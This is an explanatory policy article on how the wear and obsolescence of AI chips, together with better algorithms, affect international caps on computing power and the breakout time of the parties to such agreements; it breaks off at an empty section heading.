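# How aging AI chips affect caps on computing power and the time needed to break them

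## Chip caps, breakout time and why the age of chips matters

A chip cap is a limit, in an agreement between governments, on the specialised computer chips that each may hold, make or use for artificial intelligence. Developers build the most capable AI systems by running very large amounts of arithmetic through thousands of these chips. Several proposals for slowing or halting AI development start with limits on chips because they are expensive, few firms can make them and inspectors can count them. But chips break, and working chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so equal caps alone do not keep the parties equal. If only one party can manufacture replacements, their computing power will diverge even if both obey the rules. This changes how quickly each could break the agreement and build what it forbids.

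### Chips and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). So a small set of chips can complete a very large training run if it has enough time.

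Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's rated speed as a multiple of an H100's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The research group Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations instead. The two methods usually agree because chips can generally perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and about one and a half of them equal one H100, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025) in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. All these figures come from published specifications, and real performance can differ, which matters when choosing a unit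 for a treaty.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### Limits on stocks, production and use

A limit on stocks caps how many chips, or how much computing power, a party may have at one time. Its strictest form is a frozen stock, to which the party may add no newer chips. A limit on production caps how many chips factories may make in a year and does not affect chips already in data centres. A limit on use restricts what may run on the chips, for instance by banning training runs above a certain size, but does not limit how many a party owns.

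Inspectors can check a limit on the stock of chips by counting them. Checking a limit on use is harder, because inspectors have to know what the chips have been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, in which a data centre keeps a register of its workloads and a verifier confirms the entries, perhaps by running some of the workloads again. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Enforcing a limit on use therefore still depends partly on the size of the stock, since every added chip adds hours that somebody must account for.

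Most published proposals focus on how chips are used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight of these proposals by whether they prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, or find hidden chips. Two of the eight include caps on chip production. The paper's lists have no separate category for a cap on a party's total holdings.

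### A draft agreement as the main example

The most detailed of these proposals is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and hold vetoes over its technical body.

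The draft centers on two thresholds for training runs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training. That ceiling is lower than the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. The ceiling drops to 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement.

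To enforce the thresholds, the parties would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold undetected but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

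This draft lets chip production continue. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, through the attachment of its high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor), to a declared facility. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both leading powers. Scher and colleagues explain that chip sales are less worrying because a chip typically serves for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many years after its owner has left the agreement.

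The draft thus limits how parties use chips but sets no ceiling on how many they may own. A party that kept every chip under monitoring could double its holdings without breaching the draft. The only limit on quantity is an optional cap on annual production, which the leading powers may set together at a level meant to leave room for replacing aging chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips and better ways of fabricating them. If that restriction held, replacements would improve more slowly, and the failure of old chips would matter more than the better performance of new ones.

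Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research on AI methods, because a limit on training would leave other ways to improve AI systems. Finke (2026) likewise argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving them under such a limit.

No binding international cap on AI chips appears to be in force in December 2026. The United States and China have made more modest agreements. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

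### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time runs from a party's decision to break an agreement until it has the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. For Scher and colleagues that capability is superintelligence. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other parties discover it. They then need time to respond, whether by sanctions, by disabling a data centre or by restarting their own programmes. An agreement protects them only if

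breakout time > detection time + response time.

If the inequality fails, the others learn of the violation too late to change the result. A party that expects this has less reason to comply, and its rivals, who can make the same calculation, have less reason to trust it.

A party's breakout time and the other parties' warning time may start at different moments. A party can decide to break out and then spend a year on preparations that the rules permit, such as buying chips for a monitored facility. Inspectors see the purchases but have no grounds to object. The other parties get usable warning only from the part of the breakout that follows the first violation. In an open breakout, where a government expels the inspectors and takes over its own declared chips, detection is immediate and the outcome depends on how fast the other parties can respond.

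Existing chips shorten breakout time because they let a violator skip the slowest steps. Scher and colleagues address the objection that this makes their draft too permissive. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. They keep the chips anyway because the chips are useful and they think monitoring can work. Data centres take far less time to build than a chip industry. Finke cites about four months for the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and twelve for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale, and therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement.

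The computation itself can be even quicker. If sixteen H100s take two years to pass 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the reliable limit of satellite surveillance there too. With a forbidden run this short, outsiders cannot count on catching it while it is under way, so their warning has to come from on-site inspectors or from knowing where the chips are. The 28 hours is not an estimate of breakout time, because passing 10^24 FLOP is a long way from building superintelligence.

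No count will find every chip. Under Plan A, a proposal by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would move their chips to licensed, inspected sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the other 1.5 percent were missing from the world stock at the end of 2025, that would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors track all new production, the hidden stock cannot grow, and its chips will age like any others.

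The inequality can also hold when the agreement is signed and fail later, even if the quality of inspection doesn't change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries that both pause development while the one behind considers advancing in secret. The leader must detect the advance and restart before the follower catches up. Both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more of it to use. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. Detection that takes ten months is therefore fast enough in the first month of the agreement but too slow after a year, even if both countries have complied.

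Gan's figures are illustrations based on assumed inputs, and "catching up" is a lesser step than building superintelligence. In the same model, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone once the leader restarts, so the shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. The conclusion that the time to respond shrinks as the hardware behind a pause grows relies on fewer assumptions than the specific figures do.

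### Equal stocks and a single producer

In Gan's calculation, computing power grows at the same rate on both sides. The harder case for a chip cap is when only one side can renew its hardware. Suppose Party A and Party B sign an agreement when they have equal stocks of chips from the same generation. Party A has factories that make AI chips, while Party B can neither make nor buy new ones. On the first day, their breakout times are the same, to the extent that hardware determines them.

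Some of B's chips then fail (wear), and B cannot replace them. The surviving chips lose value relative to newer ones (obsolescence). A's options in the meantime depend on the kind of limit. If the cap counts chips, A can raise its computing power by replacing old chips with the same number of new ones. If the cap is on computing power, A can stay at the cap while B falls below it. A limit on use alone, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would let A expand its stock of chips.

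B can remain a threat as its chips become obsolete, because an old chip that still works is as fast as it was when new. Obsolescence weakens B relative to A, but only wear lengthens the time B would need to complete a training run of a given size. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the computation a given capability requires, shortens the time both sides need to reach that capability. B could therefore end up further behind A than when it signed the agreement, yet closer to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent.

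Over the same years, A gets both newer chips and better methods, so its breakout time may fall faster than B's. The difference between the two times is the breakout gap. The gap affects B's security because a shorter breakout time for A leaves B less time to detect a violation and respond, and B must respond with an aging stock of chips.

Without an agreement, chip aging has little visible effect. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever failed. A cap would remove that growth, so this shortcut would no longer be safe. Real parties would also start with unequal computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent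 to China. Starting A and B as equals separates the effect of replacement from the lead that one side already has. The question is then how large the breakout gap becomes after both parties have complied for five or ten years, and whether B would still want to be bound by the agreement by then.

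## How AI chips wear out and fall behind newer ones

The breakout gap between A and B depends partly on how fast B loses chips it cannot replace. Published estimates of an AI chip's life range from one year to more than eight, largely because people measure different events. Some count faults that stop a computation, others count chips that operators have thrown away, and accountants count the years an owner expects to use the chip. B's ability to break an agreement depends most on how many of its chips still run.

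### Interruptions and dead chips

The most widely repeated failure rate, 9 percent a year, is based on data from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company trained a large language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units). Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. It attributed 148 of the unexpected stops to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, 54 to software bugs, and 35 to network switches and cables.

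Tom's Hardware, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, converted these counts into a yearly rate. The 148 and 72 faults add up to 220, or 1.3 per hundred chips in 54 days, which is about 9 per hundred over a year. In CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), the data scientist David Bader gave the same figure, about 9 percent, for the share of GPUs that will fail in a year, and about 5 percent for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers.

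But the 220 interruptions do not necessarily mean 220 dead chips. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all until engineers restart the job from a saved copy. Some faults disappear when the operator resets the chip, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, but that doesn't prove the chips survived, since automated systems can also swap a broken server for a spare. Epoch AI counts all 268 interruptions with GPU-related causes, or one for every nine years that a chip runs. It treats nine years as a lower bound on the average lifespan because many of the faults may not have permanently disabled a chip.

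A better measure is how many chips operators replace. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) tracked 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four chips. The H100s had 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two. That is about 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s per year. The A100s averaged more than thirteen critical errors per chip per year, so counting every error as a dead chip would greatly overstate how often they fail.

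The repair procedure explains the difference. The operators let other jobs on the affected server finish and then reboot it, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study. They replace the chip only if the server still fails its health check.

Delta's replacement rates may understate those of a company that trains models around the clock. Delta's A100s were busy 51 percent of the time and its H100s 41 percent, and liquid cooling kept both at around 40°C. The H100 rate is also imprecise because it is based on only two replacements, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3 percent a year. The counts leave out the initial test period, when the operators found and removed defective hardware. This omission matters less for a frozen stock, because most of its chips would already have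 passed that stage.

Delta's H100s also show how a chip can use up its spare memory. When part of the memory goes bad, the chip can substitute a spare row of memory cells. The H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as Delta's A100s but the same limit of 512 substitutions. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed substitutions on the H100s and none on the A100s, although they watched the A100s for six times as long. Memory faults led to both H100 replacements. Manufacturers package this memory together with the processor, so an operator can't simply plug in a new module and may have to replace a processor that still works.

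### Titan and other old machines

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had a much worse experience with Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had replaced roughly 8,500 of them, or 45 percent, by early 2017, a little over four years after Titan began running.

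Part of this was due to one faulty component. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links the two main types of failure on Titan to failing resistors on the GPU boards. Oak Ridge also replaced many GPUs pre-emptively, so the 8,500 include some that still worked. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses a cleaned version of the Titan records, in which 4,220 of 19,319 units (22 percent) had at least one failure of either type over the machine's whole life.

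*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, nonetheless assumes that computing hardware depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year, because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before a failure. At that rate, only 41 percent of the chips would still work after three years. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads Titan's published survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom cages of the cabinets, where the cold air came in, lasted three years. After six years, the survival rate in those cages was above 90 percent in the coolest positions and a little over 60 percent in the warmest. An operator who cannot get new chips could therefore preserve more of the old ones by cooling them well.

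Other old machines kept running. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs working at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia has sold since 2020. Summit, Titan's successor, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set. This is weaker evidence than replacement records, because Amazon may have swapped single chips inside servers it kept, and we can't tell from a few surviving TPUs how many others failed.

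Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most. Tom's Hardware attributed that estimate to an unnamed Google architect. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a 2025 article for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kshirsagar used it to argue for a useful life of one to three years. Goedecke traced it to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who was apparently quoting a paid expert interview. The replacement data from Delta deserve more weight than this estimate.

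### How much of a frozen stock survives

If every working chip has the same chance of failing each year, whatever its age, the fraction still working after t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the annual failure rate. The curve flattens over time because each year's failures come out of a smaller stock. Tom's Hardware multiplied 9 percent by three and got a loss of 27 percent after three years, while the formula gives 24 percent.

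Suppose B starts with 100,000 chips. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, slightly above what Delta's operators saw with H100s, B has about 95,100 left after five years and 90,500 after ten. At 9 percent, which counts all 220 of Meta's interruptions as permanent chip failures, B has 63,800 after five years and 40,700 after ten. B would lose half its chips in 69 years at the lower rate and in just under eight at the higher one.

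The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than young ones. Engineers usually expect a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common at first, then settle at a low level and rise again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the early part of this curve at Delta. The average time between errors across the A100 system rose from 0.15 hours during testing to 1.4 hours in normal operation, and the error rate then showed no clear trend. The chips were too young to show when failures start to rise again.

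In Epoch AI's model, a chip's chance of failing depends heavily on its age. Epoch AI assumes that lifespans are normally distributed with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and tests means of three and nine years as alternatives. The five-year mean is a compromise between Titan's and Meta's failure data. The table compares these assumptions for chips that are new when the freeze begins.

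| Assumption about failures | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% a year | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Constant rate of 9% a year | 76% | 64% | 41% |
| Normal distribution, mean 5 years | 91% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Normal distribution, mean 9 years | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 25% |

The assumptions differ most at ten years, where there is the least evidence. For the first five or six years, the records from Delta and the A100s in Amazon's servers fit a low failure rate better than a mean life of five years. After that, a stock of H100s might decline slowly or mostly fail within a few years. A negotiator cannot determine B's position in year ten from present data.

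Epoch AI built its model to estimate how much computing power exists in a growing market, where the assumed chip lifetime matters less than it does in a fixed stock. In early 2025 it put the total for Nvidia's data-centre chips at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s assuming a mean life of either five or nine years, and at 3 × 10^21 assuming three. Sales had grown so fast that most chips were still too young to fail. If no new chips were added, half of them would fail within five years under the same five-year mean.

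### When spare parts and software support stop

Titan's operators wanted to replace more GPUs in 2017 but couldn't, because Nvidia no longer made that model. According to Zimmer and colleagues, the operators used an analysis by Nvidia to choose the GPUs most likely to fail and replaced only those. B would face the same shortage from the first day of a freeze, possibly without the manufacturer's advice.

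A cutoff could also cover the equipment around the chips. AI chips sit in servers, often four or eight to a machine, that also need power supplies, ordinary processors, cooling and network cards. During Meta's run, these parts caused far fewer interruptions than the GPUs did, but any of them can put a whole server out of action. An operator who can buy spares can replace the failed part, but without spares, one broken circuit board can idle eight working chips. A ban on selling B only new AI chips would therefore do less damage than a ban on everything in the server. Under the wider ban, B could still take parts from servers whose chips had died, and it could probably make cables and power supplies itself.

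Running out of spare parts raises λ in the survival formula, because faults that an operator could once repair now remove chips for good. If the rate is λ₁ for t₁ years and then λ₂ for t₂ years, the surviving fraction is exp(−λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂). Suppose B has enough spare parts to hold losses to 1 percent a year for three years, after which they rise to 5 percent a year. B would then keep 68 percent of its chips after ten years, compared with 90 percent if the parts never ran out. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since the operators in these studies could still buy parts.

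If B lost software support, its chips would stop getting updates to their drivers, the programs that let a computer control them. Existing bugs would remain, and newer AI software might not run on the chips. Nvidia keeps the source code of its drivers private. Cui and colleagues credit driver updates with part of the H100's better reliability at Delta. B could still use the versions already installed and work around known faults. Amazon, for instance, recommends switching off one error-prone control processor on Nvidia's chips and accepting slower performance.

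B also cannot put every working chip into one training run, because it needs spares to replace chips that stop. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1 percent chance of a GPU failure each hour. The job needed 20 percent more GPUs than it used at any one time if recovery took 40 minutes, and 5 percent more if recovery took five minutes. An operator with poor support and old parts is likely to recover slowly, so B's usable computing power may fall faster than its chip count.

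### How quickly newer chips overtake old ones

Nvidia's Volta generation, which includes the V100, became obsolete much faster than it wore out. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips supplied 96 percent of the computing power of all Nvidia data-centre chips in use at the start of 2020, but only 2 percent at the end of 2024. Their share fell because the total computing power of Nvidia chips grew nearly sixtyfold. The Volta chips still in use at the end of 2024 had more computing power in total than those in use at the start of 2020, about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s compared with 6 × 10^19. Their total had peaked in 2021 and then fallen by about a quarter as chips failed and owners upgraded their data centres.

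This speed is typical of recent years. A generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips about four years after its introduction. By January 2026, the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Epoch AI has also measured how long developers keep using a chip design for their largest models. It defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training computation at the time of publication. A chip's "frontier lifespan" runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The analysis leaves out any design that developers used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because they may still be using it for others. Of the gaps between frontier models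 trained on the same design, 95 percent were shorter than seven months.

The five qualifying designs since the V100 had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Several experts told CNN that a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years, which is shorter than the newer designs' median. They expected chips to do less demanding work for several more years.

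Five designs are a small sample. Developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly longer than they were. But leaving out designs still in use may make the typical lifespan look shorter, because the longest-lived recent designs are the most likely to be missing.

For an agreement, the definition of frontier lifespan matters more than these errors. A model counts as frontier because it is larger than its rivals, so a chip's frontier lifespan ends when other developers train bigger models on newer chips. An A100 can still train a model as large as any it trained in 2021. If nobody could get newer chips, the ten largest new models would have to be trained on old chips, and the frontier lifespan of those designs would last as long as enough of the chips worked.

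Supercomputers also stay in service for years after faster machines overtake them. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds that a supercomputer stays on the list of the world's 500 fastest for an average of 1.4 years but typically serves for five to seven. Titan was the leading American machine until June 2018. When its operators announced its retirement a year later, it had fallen to twelfth in the world, as HPCwire reported in *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), and researchers were still producing results on it.

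### Performance per watt

A data centre that is short of electricity may replace working chips that have years of life left. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site that has reached the limit of its power supply can still gain computing power by replacing old chips. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, or 2.5 times the work per watt. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site full of A100s could multiply its computing power by 2.5 by replacing them all with B100s, without any new power supply.

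The size of the advantage depends on the task. Kshirsagar says Nvidia's GB200 is four to five times as fast as the H100 at inference, which means running a trained model. His follow-up Princeton CITP article, *AI Chip Lifespans*, cites a price index for the claim that Nvidia's Blackwell generation is about 25 times more efficient. That figure is far above Goedecke's comparison and is given without a workload, so it is a poor basis for estimating how fast chips become obsolete in general.

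Kshirsagar argues that the gap will eventually make old chips uneconomical to run at any rent. Electricity costs alone are unlikely to do this soon. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while the lowest rent he cites for one is $2.10 an hour. Cooling, buildings and staff add to the cost, but the stronger reason to retire an old chip is that a newer one could use the same power.

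Each time one of B's chips fails, it frees some electricity that B has no newer chip to use, so B's power supply should become less of a constraint as its stock shrinks. B would pay more than A for each unit of computation, but a government trying to break out might accept that. A can use the efficiency gains to expand at its existing sites, if the agreement allows it.

### The depreciation dispute and the price of old chips

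Investors have argued over the same question because chips are now among big technology companies' largest costs. A company spreads the price of a chip over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation, instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profit even though the chip and its output stay the same.

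The large cloud companies once assumed that servers last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, says two to three years is more realistic for AI chips. In late 2025 he accused the companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar also thinks the companies' accounts overstate the chips' life by a factor of about two.

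The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. According to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing the pace of AI development. It also took a charge of about $920 million, largely for equipment it decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

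Cooper is not persuaded that the longer lives are unreasonable. Under the accounting rules, useful life is the time a particular company expects to use a chip, so two companies with different plans can assign different lives to the same hardware. A company that sells its chips after three years also deducts the resale value it expects, which reduces the difference in yearly cost. A company that assumes too long a life will later have to report higher depreciation or a loss on early retirement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

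None of these figures measures wear. Burry could be right about how soon a company will want newer chips, and the old ones could still run for ten years. Rajgopal makes this distinction by separating the price a chip would sell for today from the cost of buying the same computing capability new. When that cost falls, a chip can be economically obsolete and still work. But B cannot buy new capability at any price, so the falling cost of new chips gives it no reason to retire its own.

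Kshirsagar's follow-up reported that the rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, and that an A100 rented for $1.35. He took this as evidence that the market for older chips was too weak to support a life of five or six years. By May 2026, however, rents had risen. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

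The reason was a shortage of new chips. Demand for AI had grown faster than factories could expand production of processors and memory, and a new factory takes years to build. CNAS adds that Meta decided to keep some older data centres in service for longer because it could not get enough new servers. Electricity had most often been the tightest limit on new computing power in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the supply of chips became the tightest limit, which weakened the case for scrapping old chips to save power.

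Rajgopal warns that prices swing with shortages and gluts, so one high price does not show how long a chip stays valuable. But in this episode, a shortage raised the value of a chip designed several years earlier, even though factories were producing more chips than ever. A treaty that cut production would also tend to raise the value of older chips, although limits on AI training could reduce demand for them.

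### If nobody makes new chips

Chips become obsolete only if somebody makes better ones. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a party whose stock stayed the same that year ended it with a third of its earlier share of the total. Wear at 9 percent a year, the high rate in the earlier example, would take more than seven years to disable half of that party's chips.

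A halt on production everywhere would largely stop this relative decline, because the newest design on the day of the halt would remain the newest and neither party could gain by upgrading. Some differences would remain, since one side might hold more of the latest chips or have some it had not yet installed. Chips would continue to wear out on both sides, but this would change the parties' relative computing power only to the extent that their failure rates differed. If A lost 1 percent of its chips a year and B lost 3 percent, two equal stocks would shrink to 90 and 74 percent of their original size after ten years.

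The age of the chips when the halt begins could matter more than their speed. If the failure rate is constant, old and new chips are equally likely to keep working for another three years. If failures instead cluster around five years of age, as in Epoch AI's model, 91 percent of new chips would still work three years into the halt, but only 28 percent of chips that were already three years old when it began.

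## How better software raises what old chips can do

Even at the high failure rate of 9 percent a year, B would have 64 percent of its chips after five years. Better methods could more than make up for that loss, because B could use them on its remaining chips.

### Effective computing power

Effective computing power is the computing power of the surviving hardware multiplied by the improvement in methods since a chosen starting date:

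E(t) = H × S(t) × gᵗ.

Here H is the computing power of the original stock, S(t) is the fraction of chips still working after t years, and g is the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is 3, one chip can do after a year what took three of the same chips at the start.

Suppose g is 3, B loses 9 percent of its chips a year and A doubles its hardware every year. After five years, the methods are 243 times as efficient, so B's effective computing power has grown 155-fold despite the chips it has lost. A's hardware has grown 32-fold. If both parties use the same methods, g cancels out of the ratio between them, and B has 2 percent of A's computing power. Wear alone would cancel B's gain from better methods only if two-thirds of its chips failed every year.

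A freeze on hardware would stop only part of the growth in effective computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If hardware stopped growing, better software would still raise effective computing power about 2.5-fold a year.

### How fast methods improve

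The usual value for g, about 3, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in the same few collections of text. They began with a known formula for a model's prediction error,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models were larger and had read more text, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so these rates give the saving in computation. The computation needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for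 the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months.

This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

Estimates from newer models are mostly higher and even less certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute behind the draft treaty, uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least training computation. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a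 median of about ten, but calls this method quite unreliable.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how comparing the training computation of two similar models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that gain recurred every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year. Based on a review of published estimates, Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

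The high figures measure catching up with an existing capability. Developers can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the high figures may describe how fast B could match something A has already built but probably overstate how fast B could build something new.

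At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 2.1-fold gain a year from 2012 to 2023, based on experiments with old and new methods. The table shows the factor by which B's effective computing power would grow in five years at three of these rates.

| Yearly gain from better methods | No chips fail | 1% a year fail | 9% a year fail |
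|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 41 | 39 | 26 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 231 | 155 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 95,000 | 64,000 |

The choice of failure rate changes the result less than twofold, while the choice of g changes it more than two-thousandfold. Tenfold gains might not continue for five years, especially under a cap. Even so, B's effective computing power depends much more on research than on how often its chips fail.

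### AI systems that speed up the research

AI systems now do part of this research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses internal data to examine the effect at one leading developer. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

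METR measured how fast the models improved, which is not the same as g. But gains in methods compound, so if research on methods also went twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold.

Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips over this period. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once one counts them. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

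(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

By this formula, cutting research computing power to a tenth while keeping labour the same would slow progress to about 35 percent of its former pace. A threefold yearly gain would become about 1.5-fold, and the gain over five years would fall from 243-fold to sevenfold. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules restricting computing power for research.

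### Which gains reach old chips

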